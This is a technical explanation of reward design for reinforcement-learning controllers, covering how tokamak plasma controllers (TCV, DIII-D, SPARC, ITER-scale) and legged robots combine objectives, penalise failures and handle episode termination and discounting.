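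Suppose three objectives have equal weights and qualities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and α is −5. The multiplier is exp(−4.5), or 0.011, for each objective at 0.9 and exp(−1), or 0.368, for the one at 0.2. The worst objective therefore counts 33 times as much as either of the others, and the score is 0.24. The table compares this score with two other averages and shows what happens when one quality changes.

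| Qualities | Mean | Geometric mean | Smooth max, α = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 |

With the mean, a gain of 0.1 raises the score by the same amount whichever quality improves. The geometric mean rises about four times as much when the worst quality improves as when one of the best does. With the smooth max, raising a quality from 0.9 to 1.0 slightly lowers the score, because the improved quality loses weight in the average and this lowers the score more than the improvement raises it. Differentiating the formula shows that this happens for any quality that exceeds the combined score by more than 1/|α|, which is 0.2 here. Unlike a weighted sum, the smooth max can therefore score a dominated outcome above the one that dominates it. The effect disappears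 once the worst quality is close to the others.

Weights also matter less than in a weighted sum. Tripling the weight of one of the objectives at 0.9 raises the ordinary mean from 0.67 to 0.76, but the smooth max only from 0.24 to 0.28. A designer can usually change the priorities more by moving the good and bad values than by changing the weights.

The formula applies at each step, not to the totals of an episode. This suits a plasma, which needs the right shape and current at the same time. A controller that got only the shape right on even steps and only the current right on odd steps would average 0.5 on both objectives, but its worst quality would be 0 at every step. The reward depends only on the present plasma and its targets, so the policy needs no record of earlier rewards. The reward can therefore use quantities that the simulator calculates but no sensor on TCV measures directly.

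The policies also behaved in ways the reward did not specify, some useful and some harmful. When the reward covered only position and current, training produced a round plasma, which was a good solution because round plasmas, unlike stretched ones, do not tend to run away vertically. In another case, the policy used some of the shaping coils in place of a central coil, which put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The team then added a reward term for keeping the currents in the two central coil circuits close together. Another term discouraged coil currents near zero, where the power supplies could get stuck. The policy learned to cross zero quickly by using a high voltage.

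### What a lost plasma costs

Finally, Degrave and colleagues scaled the reward so that one second of control earns at most 100. One second has 10,000 steps, so each step earns between 0 and 0.01. If a termination condition is met, the simulation stops and the policy receives a large negative reward.

Some termination conditions enforce the machine's operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil or a limit on the edge safety factor. This factor describes how the magnetic field lines wind at the plasma's edge and helps to show how close the plasma is to instability. Other conditions stop the simulation in regions where the researchers knew it to be inaccurate. Without this second kind, a policy could earn a high score through behaviour that works only in the simulator. The simulator checks the conditions five times within each control step, so a brief violation between two commands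 also counts.

If the penalty has size P, the undiscounted return of a failed one-second episode lies between −P and 100 − P. With a P of 50, a policy that tracks its targets perfectly for 0.9 seconds and then loses the plasma returns 90 − 50 = 40, which is more than the 30 returned by a policy that keeps the plasma for the full second at an average score of 0.3. P must exceed 100 for every failed episode to return less than every completed one. In the experiment with two plasmas, which lasted 0.2 seconds, a P above 20 would be enough.

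Discounting changes this comparison because, with the discount factor of 0.99, the discounted future reward can never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A penalty of 50 on the next step is 50 times the most the policy could gain by continuing, and it widens the range that the critic must predict from [0, 1] to [−50, 1]. But the same penalty 389 steps (39 milliseconds) ahead counts for about 1, and 100 milliseconds ahead it counts for only 0.002.

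Such a short horizon is acceptable because plasmas fail quickly. In the most stretched plasma that the team controlled on TCV, the vertical instability had a growth rate of over 1.4 kilohertz, so without correction a small displacement would grow 2.7-fold in less than a millisecond. A horizon of tens of milliseconds is long enough to include the result of such a mistake. Slower problems may be harder to learn from. If a coil current creeps towards its limit over half a second, the penalty has almost no influence on the early commands that caused the problem.

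A penalty in training makes failures rarer but can't rule them out. Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions", in which control of the plasma is lost. They advise adding a separate protection system, such as a simpler fallback controller, if a tokamak can't tolerate some kinds of disruption.

### Narrower limits on an easy task

Tracey and colleagues tested how the good and bad values affect accuracy. Their first task was to hold a simple plasma in the shape it already had. They compared the original good and bad values for the shape with a narrower pair and with a schedule that started wide and narrowed during training. The results are averages over five training runs in simulation, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

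| Limits for the shape error | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: good 0.5 cm, bad 5 cm | 0.567 ± 0.221 | 0.353 ± 0.221 |
| Narrow: good 0, bad 2.5 cm | 0.201 ± 0.057 | 0.238 ± 0.076 |
| Schedule: good 0, bad from 10 cm to 2.5 cm | 0.490 ± 0.196 | 0.450 ± 0.321 |

The narrow limits cut the shape error by 65 per cent, and the current did not suffer. The quality curves suggest why.

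| Shape error | Quality, original limits | Quality, narrow limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

Under the original limits, every error below 0.5 cm has the same quality of 1, so further precision does not increase the reward. The average error of 0.567 cm is close to that threshold. Under the narrow limits, the quality keeps rising as the error falls to zero.

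The schedule was meant to combine the advantages of a wide reward for exploration and a narrow one for precision, but it did not clearly improve on the original limits. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the changing reward disrupted the critic's learning. A shape error of 1 cm has a quality of 0.85 at the start of the schedule and 0.47 at the end, so the critic receives different targets for the same state, and its inputs do not account for the difference. The learner also trains on stored experience, and the team did not recalculate the old rewards when the formula changed. The limits stopped moving about 60 per cent of the way through training, but by then the policy was exploring less, which may have left it less able to adapt.

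### The same limits on a hard task

The second task was the snowflake, a configuration that spreads the plasma's exhaust over several places on the wall. It depends on X-points, where the magnetic field in the cross-section is zero and the plasma's boundary can therefore cross itself. The controller has to create two separate X-points and then bring them together. Tracey and colleagues applied the same narrow limits to the error in the X-points' location. One policy trained with these limits from the beginning. Another trained first with the original limits and then had a second stage of training with the narrow ones. A third policy, the control, had the second stage with no change to the reward.

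| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Original limits, then more of the same | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
| Original limits, then narrow limits | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
| Narrow limits from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |

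The two-stage method reduced the X-point error by 57 per cent compared with the original policy. Part of that reduction came from the extra training, so the control is a fairer baseline, and the reduction relative to it was 47 per cent. The control did slightly better on shape and current, perhaps because the two-stage method emphasised the X-points, but those differences were not statistically significant.

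Training with the narrow limits from the start usually failed. The policies had trouble forming the snowflake because they did not bring the second X-point to the right place. Results varied greatly between runs, giving wide confidence intervals, and the researchers think a lucky run could still succeed.

The tasks differ in how much the learner has to discover. In the easy task, the plasma starts where it should stay, so the errors are small, and the narrow curve is steep for small errors. In the snowflake task, the second X-point may start many centimetres from its target. An error of 10 cm has a quality of 0.00002 under the narrow limits, and halving the error raises this only to 0.006. Random variation in the other objectives can easily hide such a small gain. In the second stage of the two-stage method, the policy already places the X-points within about 0.7 cm of their targets. Eliminating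 that error would add about 0.06 to the quality under the original limits and about 0.37 under the narrow ones.

A strongly negative α makes the problem worse. Suppose that the X-point's quality is 0.006, the shape's is 0.5 and the current's is 0.9, with equal weights. With α = −5, the score is 0.053. If the policy improves the shape from 0.5 to 0.7, the score falls to 0.037. Tracey and colleagues point out that a better shape could be the step that leads the learner to a correct X-point, and that a strongly negative α obscures this kind of progress. In this example, it even lowers the score. An α closer to zero would reward progress on every objective, but with a weaker incentive to fix the worst one.

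Changing the reward during training had not helped on the easy task, but the second stage also changed it and succeeded. The difference in timing may explain this. The schedule altered the limits continuously while the policy was still exploring, whereas the second stage altered them once, after the policy had learned the task. The experiments don't show whether timing was the cause, because the team tried the schedule only on the easy task and the second stage only on the snowflake.

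### A score of 80 that hides a failure

The smooth max stops a good score on one objective from compensating for a bad score on another within a step. But the return adds up the rewards from all steps, so a good phase of an episode can still compensate for a bad one. Tracey and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy on the earlier sequence of stretching, moving and restoring the plasma. The return climbed smoothly to about 80 out of 100 and stayed there for a long time. The policy could hold, stretch and move the plasma, but it could not create the X-point that defines the plasma's boundary in the middle of the sequence. When it learned to do so, the return rose to nearly 100.

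This discovery normally took several days of training. The simulator needs about two seconds for each control step, so an episode of 10,000 steps takes more than five hours. Each episode also had to run through the earlier phases before reaching the difficult one. To speed up training without changing the reward, the researchers split the sequence into three parts and started some simulations at the beginning of each part, while others still ran the whole sequence. Training then reached a return of 96 in about 10 hours instead of 40.

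The fixed scale makes related tasks easy to compare. The policy for this sequence scored 98.5 on its own targets. When the team moved the target shape down without retraining the policy, it scored 97.3 at 2 cm and 84.7 at 10 cm. At 20 cm, it failed to create the required boundary and scored 33.5.

Some errors come from the policy's inputs rather than its reward. The original policies had a persistent error in the plasma current because their networks responded only to the latest measurements and could not accumulate past errors. Tracey and colleagues added the average current error so far to the inputs. In simulation, this considerably reduced the persistent error, but the shape errors grew slightly.

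### From the simulator to the machine

Controllers that were more accurate in the simulator were not always more accurate on TCV. For the easy task, the team compared an earlier controller with two new ones, both trained with updated software. Each TCV result comes from a single experiment.

| Controller | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.688 | 1.209 |
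| Updated, original limits | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated, narrow limits | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The narrow limits halved the error in simulation but increased it on the real machine, possibly because the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range simulated in training. The error was small at first and grew during the experiment, which fits this explanation. A policy trained for extreme precision may also rely more on details of the simulator, but two experiments are too few to establish that.

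In the snowflake experiment on TCV, the typical X-point error was 1.74 cm with the reward that emphasised the X-points, compared with 3.66 cm in the earlier experiment. In simulation, it was 0.27 cm. The controller brought the X-points from 34 cm apart to the intended 6.7 cm, but 0.58 seconds after it took over, the plasma began to oscillate vertically and was lost. The boundary had been switching between the two X-points. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before the loss, so it does not measure reliability.

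### Later controllers

Researchers have since used reinforcement learning for magnetic control on other tokamaks, including HL-3 in China and DIII-D in San Diego. For DIII-D, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) kept most of the TCV reward. Their three objectives are the plasma's boundary, its magnetic centre and its X-point. They use the same quality curve for all three, with a good value of 0 and a bad value of 8 cm, and combine the resulting scores using a smooth max with α = −5.

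Training episodes stop when the plasma is more than 16 cm from its target. The reward formula includes no separate failure penalty, so the policy loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards. With rewards of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.9, this loss is at most 10, for a policy that would have stayed on target. A policy that would have stayed 15 cm away loses only about 0.08, because the quality at that distance is 0.008. Stopping the episode therefore mainly saves computing time on plasmas that are already far from their target.

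The discount factors of 0.9 on DIII-D and 0.99 on TCV discount future rewards at nearly the same rate per millisecond, because the two policies acted at different frequencies. In training, the DIII-D policy acted once per millisecond and the TCV policy ten times per millisecond. Multiplying the length of a step by 1/(1 − γ) gives a planning horizon of 10 milliseconds in both cases.

On the real machine, the better DIII-D controllers kept the boundary within about 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically. A reward that concentrates on the worst objective can correct such an imbalance only if it appears in training, and Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to a difference between the simulated and real plasmas. The X-point's position depends on how the current is distributed near the plasma's edge,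 which they did not control during training.

### Limits that the operator can change

Controllers also have to shut a plasma down safely. A disruption in a future power plant could stop the machine for months, and the damage grows with the current the plasma is carrying. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to reduce the current in a simulation of SPARC, a tokamak designed to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat the plasma. The current had to fall from 8.7 million amperes to below 2 million while eight other quantities stayed within limits.

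The reward includes penalties for exceeding these limits, and the episode ends if the simulation leaves a wider set of bounds. For example, one quantity measures how strongly the current is concentrated in the plasma's core. Its limit varied between 2 and 3 during training, but the episode ended only if the quantity left the range from 0.5 to 6. A policy that slightly exceeds the limit is therefore penalised but can still recover.

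A common penalty term is a barrier, which grows without bound as a quantity approaches its limit. A simple barrier is ln(1 − u), where u is the quantity as a fraction of its limit. It gives −0.7 at half the limit, −2.3 at 90 per cent and −4.6 at 99 per cent. At the limit it is minus infinity, and beyond the limit it is undefined. A single infinite reward would make the critic's targets diverge, so the barrier has to be clipped from below. With a floor of −5 and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of the penalties can't fall below −500. As with any reward floor, a quantity at 101 per cent of its limit then scores the same as one at 150 per cent.

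Wang and colleagues gave their policy the limits as an input, so an operator can tighten or relax them without retraining. The policy mostly stayed within the limits. Under strict settings, it slightly exceeded the limit on current concentration at the end, and it had trouble keeping the plasma's energy from changing too fast. Raising the penalty for violations did not solve the second problem. The researchers suspect that no policy could have met that limit in some cases, because the plasma loses energy abruptly when it passes from one state of confinement to another. If so, a larger penalty would lower the score in those cases without preventing the violations.

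### A product of two qualities

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) uses a simpler formula. The controller acts on a simulated plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak in France. It adjusts the plasma's current, heating power and elongation (how far the plasma is stretched vertically) to reach targets for the stored energy and the edge safety factor. The same kind of curve as before converts each error into a quality, which is 1 at zero error and 0.1 at an error of 200 megajoules in the stored energy or 2.0 in the safety factor. The reward is the product of the two qualities, so it is high only when both are high. A failed step receives a reward of −1.

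In tests with 100 pairs of targets, the policy brought both quantities within 5 per cent of their targets 85 times. In the other 15 cases, it usually kept the stored energy close to its target and gave up accuracy in the safety factor. With targets of 402 megajoules and 3.10, for example, the energy was 2.5 per cent too low and the safety factor was 15.2 per cent too high. This priority comes from the two reference values. Choi and colleagues explain that at such targets, a given percentage error in the energy lowers the reward more than the same percentage error in the safety factor.

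The priority should reverse at low energies, because the curves use absolute errors rather than percentages. One per cent of 159 megajoules is 0.8 per cent of 200 megajoules, while one per cent of a safety factor of 5.39 is 2.7 per cent of 2.0. As expected, the policy missed the energy target by 12.7 per cent and the safety factor target by only 1.7 per cent. These priorities followed from two fixed reference values, and nobody had chosen to value energy more in one region and the safety factor more in another.

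The product also affected the order in which the policy corrected errors. When the energy target jumped from 200 to 300 megajoules, the policy quickly raised the energy and let the safety factor drift from its target. It corrected the safety factor once the energy was nearly right. The energy's quality recovered faster than the safety factor's quality fell, so the product rose for most of the change. Discounting favours this strategy because it gives early gains more weight.

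An episode fails if the stored energy leaves the range from 100 to 700 megajoules or if the simulator can't solve its equations. A failed step scores −1. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward over a long future is about 80 for a policy that earns 0.8 per step, so the penalty adds little to the loss from failing. For a policy that earns only 0.01 per step, the expected future reward is about 1, so the penalty doubles the loss. On TCV, the penalty was larger than the future reward, which was never worth more than 1.

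| Controller | How it combines qualities | Reward per step | Discount factor | Largest discounted reward ahead | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2022 | Smooth max or geometric mean | 0 to 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | Episode ends with a large penalty |
| DIII-D, 2025 | Smooth max | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 10 | Episode ends |
| ITER-scale simulation, 2026 | Product | 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 100 | Episode ends with −1 |

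In all three designs, every step without a failure earns at least zero, so the agent can't escape negative rewards by ending an episode early. All of the ITER-scale controller's test episodes ran to the end, although its failure penalty was only 1. That result comes from one training run in simulation, where the permitted range of stored energy was much wider than the range of the targets.

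## Legged robots: when penalties make falling the best choice

In the tokamak controllers, every step without a failure earned at least zero. Rewards for walking robots usually mix positive terms with penalties, so an ordinary step can score below zero. A robot can then raise its return by falling over.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal with a typical walking reward. They simulated thousands of copies at once, and training took under 4 minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground. The policy receives a commanded speed and turning rate and sets target positions for the joints 50 times a second. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms, with each weight multiplied by the step length of 0.02 seconds.

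| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Match the commanded horizontal speed | 1 |
| Match the commanded turning rate | 0.5 |
| Time each foot spends in the air, minus half a second | 2 |
| Vertical speed, squared | −4 |
| Rolling and pitching speed, squared | −0.05 |
| Joint speeds and accelerations, squared | −0.001 |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 |
| Changes in the target joint positions, squared | −0.25 |
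| Number of collisions | −0.001 |

The first two terms are bounded because each converts its error into a score between 0 and 1 with the curve exp(−error²/0.25). Being 0.5 m/s off the commanded speed scores 0.37, and being 1 m/s off scores 0.02. The penalties have no limit. If the body moves up or down at 0.5 m/s, the vertical penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the maximum score for speed tracking. A robot that has not yet learned to walk tracks its command badly and jerks about, so it gets little reward from the bounded terms and large penalties from the others.

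None of the nine terms penalises a crash. When the robot's body hits the ground, the episode ends, and the robot loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards.

### Why falling can pay

Suppose the penalties exceed the positive terms by 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.99, walking forever gives a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. Falling after 100 steps gives −6.3, falling after 10 steps gives about −1, and falling at once gives about 0. Falling sooner always raises the return, so training steadily pushes the robot towards falling at once.

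A gait that beats falling may still exist. Skilled walking that earned 0.02 per step, for example, would return 2. But the learner improves its policy through small changes, and from a clumsy gait at −0.1 per step, falling sooner is a much smaller change than walking well. Shorter episodes also give the robot less practice at staying up. If the penalty weights are so large that even the best gait scores below zero, falling is the optimal policy, and a better algorithm will only find it more reliably.

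### A floor at zero

One remedy is to raise every negative step reward to zero. LeggedGym-Ex, a toolkit derived from code that Rudin and colleagues released, does this by default through an option called "only_positive_rewards" (LeggedGym-Ex, *legged_robot_config.py*). The program adds up the weighted terms, then sets the total to zero if it is negative (LeggedGym-Ex, *Developing Custom Reward Functions*).

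With the floor, the clumsy robot earns 0 whether it keeps walking or falls. This removes the reason to fall, but the robot has no reason to stay up until some of its steps score above zero. As with any reward floor, improvements below it also earn nothing, such as raising the sum for a step from −0.3 to −0.1.

The floor can also change which gait is best. Over a stride of ten steps, a smooth gait earns 0.02 per step, for a total of 0.20. A stomping gait earns 0.03 on nine steps and −1 on the tenth, when the foot slams into the ground.

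| Gait | Total without a floor | Total with a floor at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stomping | −0.73 | 0.27 |

The smooth gait scores much higher without the floor, but the stomping gait scores higher with it, because the impact then takes away only one step's reward. A floor on each step therefore weakens the penalties that arrive in short bursts, such as those for impacts and collisions.

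A failure penalty has to come after the floor to do more than cancel that step's positive terms. If a designer adds a penalty of 100 to the other terms and then applies the floor, the fall scores 0. In LeggedGym-Ex, the default weight of the termination penalty is zero, so unless the user changes it, a robot that falls loses only its future rewards.

### A bonus for staying up

A second remedy is a survival bonus, a fixed positive reward for each step on which the robot has not fallen. In the example above, any bonus over 0.1 per step would make the clumsy gait worth more than a fall. Unlike the floor, the bonus preserves the difference in reward between a bad step and a slightly better one.

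Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. The rest of the reward favours forward speed and penalises effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. They trained each version ten times and compared the policies using scores that excluded the bonus. A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, did far better than the other two. With no bonus, the robot did not learn a basic walk and fell forwards. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

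The second failure happens because a robot that is learning to walk sometimes falls, and when it falls it loses all the later bonuses. Between two policies that never fall, the bonus makes no difference, since the robot collects it whether it walks or stands. Suppose that walking earns 1 more per step than standing but carries a 1 per cent risk of a fall at every step, while standing carries no risk. With γ = 0.99, the returns are as follows.

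| Survival bonus | Standing still | Walking with a 1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 5 | 500 | 302 |

At a bonus of 5, the robot would have to learn to walk much more safely before walking earned more reward than standing, and it can't learn that without practice. The table makes a bonus of 0 look better than it is, because it assumes that the robot can already walk for about 100 steps. An untrained robot can't, and it probably gets more speed reward from toppling forwards than from its first attempts at a step.

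How the policy controls the joints also affects this. Reda and colleagues compared policies that set the torque of each joint with policies that set a target angle, which a simple controller then holds. With target angles, a robot can stand by outputting the same numbers at every step, so it learns to stand very early and the bonus rewards it for continuing to stand. The researchers avoided this by training from more varied starting poses until the robot had mastered a basic gait, then returning to the usual one.

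*SoloParkour* (2024), which trained a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, combines a survival bonus of 0.5 per step with a floor at zero. The bonus largely fixes the floor's main weakness, which is that it gives every step with a negative total the same reward. A step whose other terms sum to −0.3 earns 0.2, and improving the sum to −0.1 raises this to 0.4. The floor takes effect only when the other terms sum to less than −0.5.

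### A penalty for the failure itself

The designer can penalise falls instead of rewarding survival. If continuing to walk has a return of −10 and falling gives a reward of −20, the robot does better to keep walking. The size of the penalty needed depends on the other rewards and the discount factor, as the next section explains. A fall penalty doesn't increase the return from walking, so if the robot can avoid most penalties by standing still, it does even better to stand still.

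*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a large collision penalty to train a four-legged robot to run between obstacles. The robot receives −100 for an undesired collision, defined as any contact with the body, thighs or calves, or a foot hitting something sideways. The term for running fast has a weight of 10 and reaches its maximum at 4.5 m/s, which is faster than the robot can run. At the robot's peak speed of 3.1 m/s, the term yields 6.9 per step, so one step with a collision cancels 14 or 15 steps of speed reward. Other terms reward reaching the goal and, with a weight of −20, penalise standing idle on the way.

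The policy ran fast and avoided many collisions, but He and colleagues did not consider it safe enough on its own. They ran it for 200,000 simulated episodes and trained another network on the results to predict whether the robot would reach its goal without a collision. On the real robot, when the predicted risk rises above a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers towards a motion that lowers it.

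The researchers first trained the prediction network on a failure signal that was −1 before a collision and jumped to 1 when it happened. This signal gave no warning before impact, and the network missed collisions at the sides of obstacles. They then relabelled the ten steps up to and including each collision so that the signal rose gradually from −0.8 to 1, which gave sensible predictions. A penalty that arrives only at impact has a similar drawback, because the critic has to learn which earlier movements led to the collision.

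### Multiplying instead of adding

A product of terms between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so it gives the robot no reason to fall. Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, built a reward this way for simulated robots with two and four legs:

reward = survival × (1 − power/maximum power) × (1 − torque/maximum torque).

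The survival factor is 1 while the robot's centre of mass stays inside a permitted band and 0 once it leaves. A robot that uses 20 per cent of its maximum power and 40 per cent of its maximum torque receives a reward of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 per step. With a discount factor of 0.995, these rewards add up to about 96 over a long future, and the robot loses all of them if it falls.

Nothing in this formula rewards forward movement. With an ordinary definition of survival, the best policy would be to stand as still as possible. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues prevent this by making the band follow the motion of a weight bouncing along on a spring, a simple model of how many animals run. The band limits speed as well as height, so a robot that stops moving leaves the band and ends the episode. With this reward, the robots learned regular gaits without recordings of animals to imitate or instructions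 about when to move each leg.

The formula works with two effort terms, but multiplying many terms makes the reward very small. If a designer made each of the ANYmal reward's nine terms a factor, a robot scoring 0.8 on all of them would receive 0.13 per step. A robot early in training that scored 0.5 on each would receive 0.002, and raising one factor to 0.6 would add only 0.0004. If any factor is 0, improving the others adds nothing, the same loss of information that a floor causes.

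### Ending the rewards by degrees

Engineers often have definite limits in mind, such as a maximum torque, but have to express them as penalty weights. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) replaced such penalties with explicit constraints, which left only one reward coefficient to tune. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) enforced constraints more simply, by treating each violation as a partial end to the episode.

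For each constraint, the program measures how far the robot exceeds the limit and divides this by the largest violation in recent training data, smoothed over time. It caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a maximum probability for that constraint. The largest of these values is δ, the probability that the robot's rewards end at this step.

For example, suppose the torque limit is 3 newton metres and a joint applies 3.6, a violation of 0.6. If the largest recent violation is 1.2 and the maximum probability is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125. The program applies δ deterministically, multiplying the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, or 0.875. A robot that committed the same violation on every step would keep about 7 per cent of its return at γ = 0.99.

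The simulation continues after a violation, so the robot can still learn to recover. If it reduces the torque from 3.6 to 3.3, δ halves and the reward rises immediately. With an ordinary termination, either torque would end the episode and the learner could not tell them apart.

The method requires rewards that are never negative. If the expected future return is −10, multiplying it by 0.875 raises it to −8.75, so the robot gains by breaking its limits. This is a milder form of the incentive to fall. *SoloParkour* also uses the method, which explains why it needs the survival bonus and the floor.

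Chane-Sane and colleagues compared their method with two stricter versions of it and with N-P3O, a constrained learning method that adds violation penalties to the training objective. Each robot learned to walk on flat ground in simulation under more than 60 constraints. The results are averages over four training runs.

| Method | Total reward | Time with a torque violation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards end at any violation | 0 | – |
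| Maximum probability of 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593 ± 50 | 8% ± 1% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 ± 6 | 0.5% ± 0.3% |

Both strict versions failed completely. An untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so its rewards ended almost immediately and it had nothing to learn from. The successful version has a maximum probability of 1 only for dangerous events (knee or body collisions and excessive foot forces). For all other constraints, the maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore before it has to comply. The comparison with N-P3O is less conclusive, because the team wrote its own version of that method and had to turn two of the constraints into rewards to make it learn properly.

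Constraints can also be too strict for a trained robot. Some of the 60 constraints govern style, such as keeping the body level, and the method normally switches these off on rough ground. A robot can't climb onto a platform as high as its own body without tilting. When the researchers left the style constraints on, the real robot crossed the stairs, slope and platform of a test course in 34 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent under the normal method.

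### When time runs out

Every remedy so far assumes that an episode ends only when the robot fails. But simulated episodes also end at a time limit, so that the robots can practise on new terrain and with new commands. In the ANYmal training, the limit was 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. A robot that is walking well when it reaches the limit has not failed, and on a real floor it would keep walking.

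If the program treats the time limit as a fall, the critic receives contradictory targets. For example, if a robot steadily earns 0.02 per step, so that its future is worth 2, the critic's target is 0.02 + 0.99 × 2 = 2 on an ordinary step but only 0.02 on the last step before the limit. The critic can't predict this difference because its inputs describe the robot and the terrain but not the time. Falls don't cause this problem because the critic can learn to predict them from the robot's posture.

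The solution is to add the critic's estimate of future reward when time runs out, but not after a fall. This is called bootstrapping. Rudin and colleagues trained robots with and without it on flat and rough terrain. Bootstrapping greatly reduced the critic's error and raised the total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent. Training could succeed without it, so the mistake is easy to overlook. Reda and colleagues found significant improvements with a different algorithm, especially for two simulated bodies that reach the time limit more often.

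The reverse mistake, bootstrapping after a fall, would again leave falls unpunished, because the toppled robot would receive credit for a future in which it goes on walking. Designers therefore have to classify every way an episode can end. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a humanoid robot 90 cm tall. It counts running out of time and leaving the prepared terrain as interruptions, so the critic's estimate replaces the missing future rewards. It also counts a joint speed above 50 radians per second as an interruption, because it treats that limit as a numerical safeguard rather than a mistake by the robot. Contact between the torso and an obstacle, or a violent acceleration, resets the episode as a failure.

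A tilt of more than 63 degrees triggers probabilistic termination, as in Constraints as Terminations. Each step from then on has a 1 per cent chance of ending the episode, which gives the robot an average of 100 steps, or two seconds, to regain its balance and learn from the attempt.

In some tasks, the time limit is a real deadline. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal six seconds to reach a target between 1 and 5 metres away. The policy and the critic both receive the remaining time as an input, so the critic can predict when the episode will end. Training became more stable when the researchers removed the bootstrapping.

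Without bootstrapping, however, nothing after the deadline affects the return. The main reward depends on the robot's distance from the target during a final period. When that period was too short, robots learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In the simulator, the episode ended before they hit the ground, but a real robot would have crashed. A final period of one second was long enough to make the robots stop in a stable position.

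### Robots that stand still

In the same task, robots also developed an unwanted habit of waiting near their starting point and then running to the target just before the deadline. Rudin and colleagues trace this to discounting. The reward for arriving comes at the end however early the robot arrives, but the penalties for torque, acceleration and impacts come whenever it moves, and later penalties count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps in the future has 13 per cent of its full weight, so a late run could incur seven times the penalties of an early walk and still score better.

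To fix this, the researchers added a further penalty of 1 for each step on which the robot moves at less than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from its target. This penalises waiting, but a robot that walked in circles would also avoid it. The researchers accepted the extra term because rewarding only the final position had large advantages. A robot that must match a commanded speed at every moment loses reward whenever it slows down to prepare for a jump. When rewarded only for its final position, ANYmal reliably crossed gaps of 1.2 metres, compared with 0.15 metres for a robot trained to track speed.

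Chen and colleagues found that a humanoid trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The weights in their reward show why halting is a good choice early in training. When the command is to go straight ahead, a robot that stands upright without turning can earn 2 per step for its turning rate and 1.1 for its posture, a total of 3.1. Perfect speed tracking adds 2, so a robot that crosses can earn up to 5.1 per step, but one that falls earns nothing afterwards. If the robot either falls immediately or crosses perfectly, standing still earns more on average whenever the risk of a fall exceeds 39 per cent, and beginners on stepping stones surely fall more often than that.

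Slow, careful crossing earns even less reward, because the speed score drops quickly as the robot deviates from the command. Chen and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 1.5 whenever the forward speed is between 30 and 150 per cent of the commanded speed. The robot can slow down to place its feet without losing any of the bonus, but it gets none if it stops. In the simplified calculation, the bonus raises the acceptable risk of a fall from 39 to 53 per cent. It probably helps more by rewarding the first hesitant steps onto the obstacle, which speed tracking alone barely rewards. A reward for getting closer to a goal might have had the same effect, but the robot cannot measure its position in the world.

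The robot trained with Constraints as Terminations had a similar problem on stairs. It climbed them from the front in all 40 attempts, but sideways it succeeded in only 42.5 per cent. Its map of the terrain showed less of what lay ahead when it moved sideways, and it often did not advance. Chane-Sane and colleagues also trained a version in which tracking the commanded speed was itself a constraint, so that standing still reduced all future rewards in the same way as excessive torque. This version climbed the stairs sideways in 85 per cent of attempts, but exceeded the torque limit 1.8 per cent of the time on those stairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for the original version.

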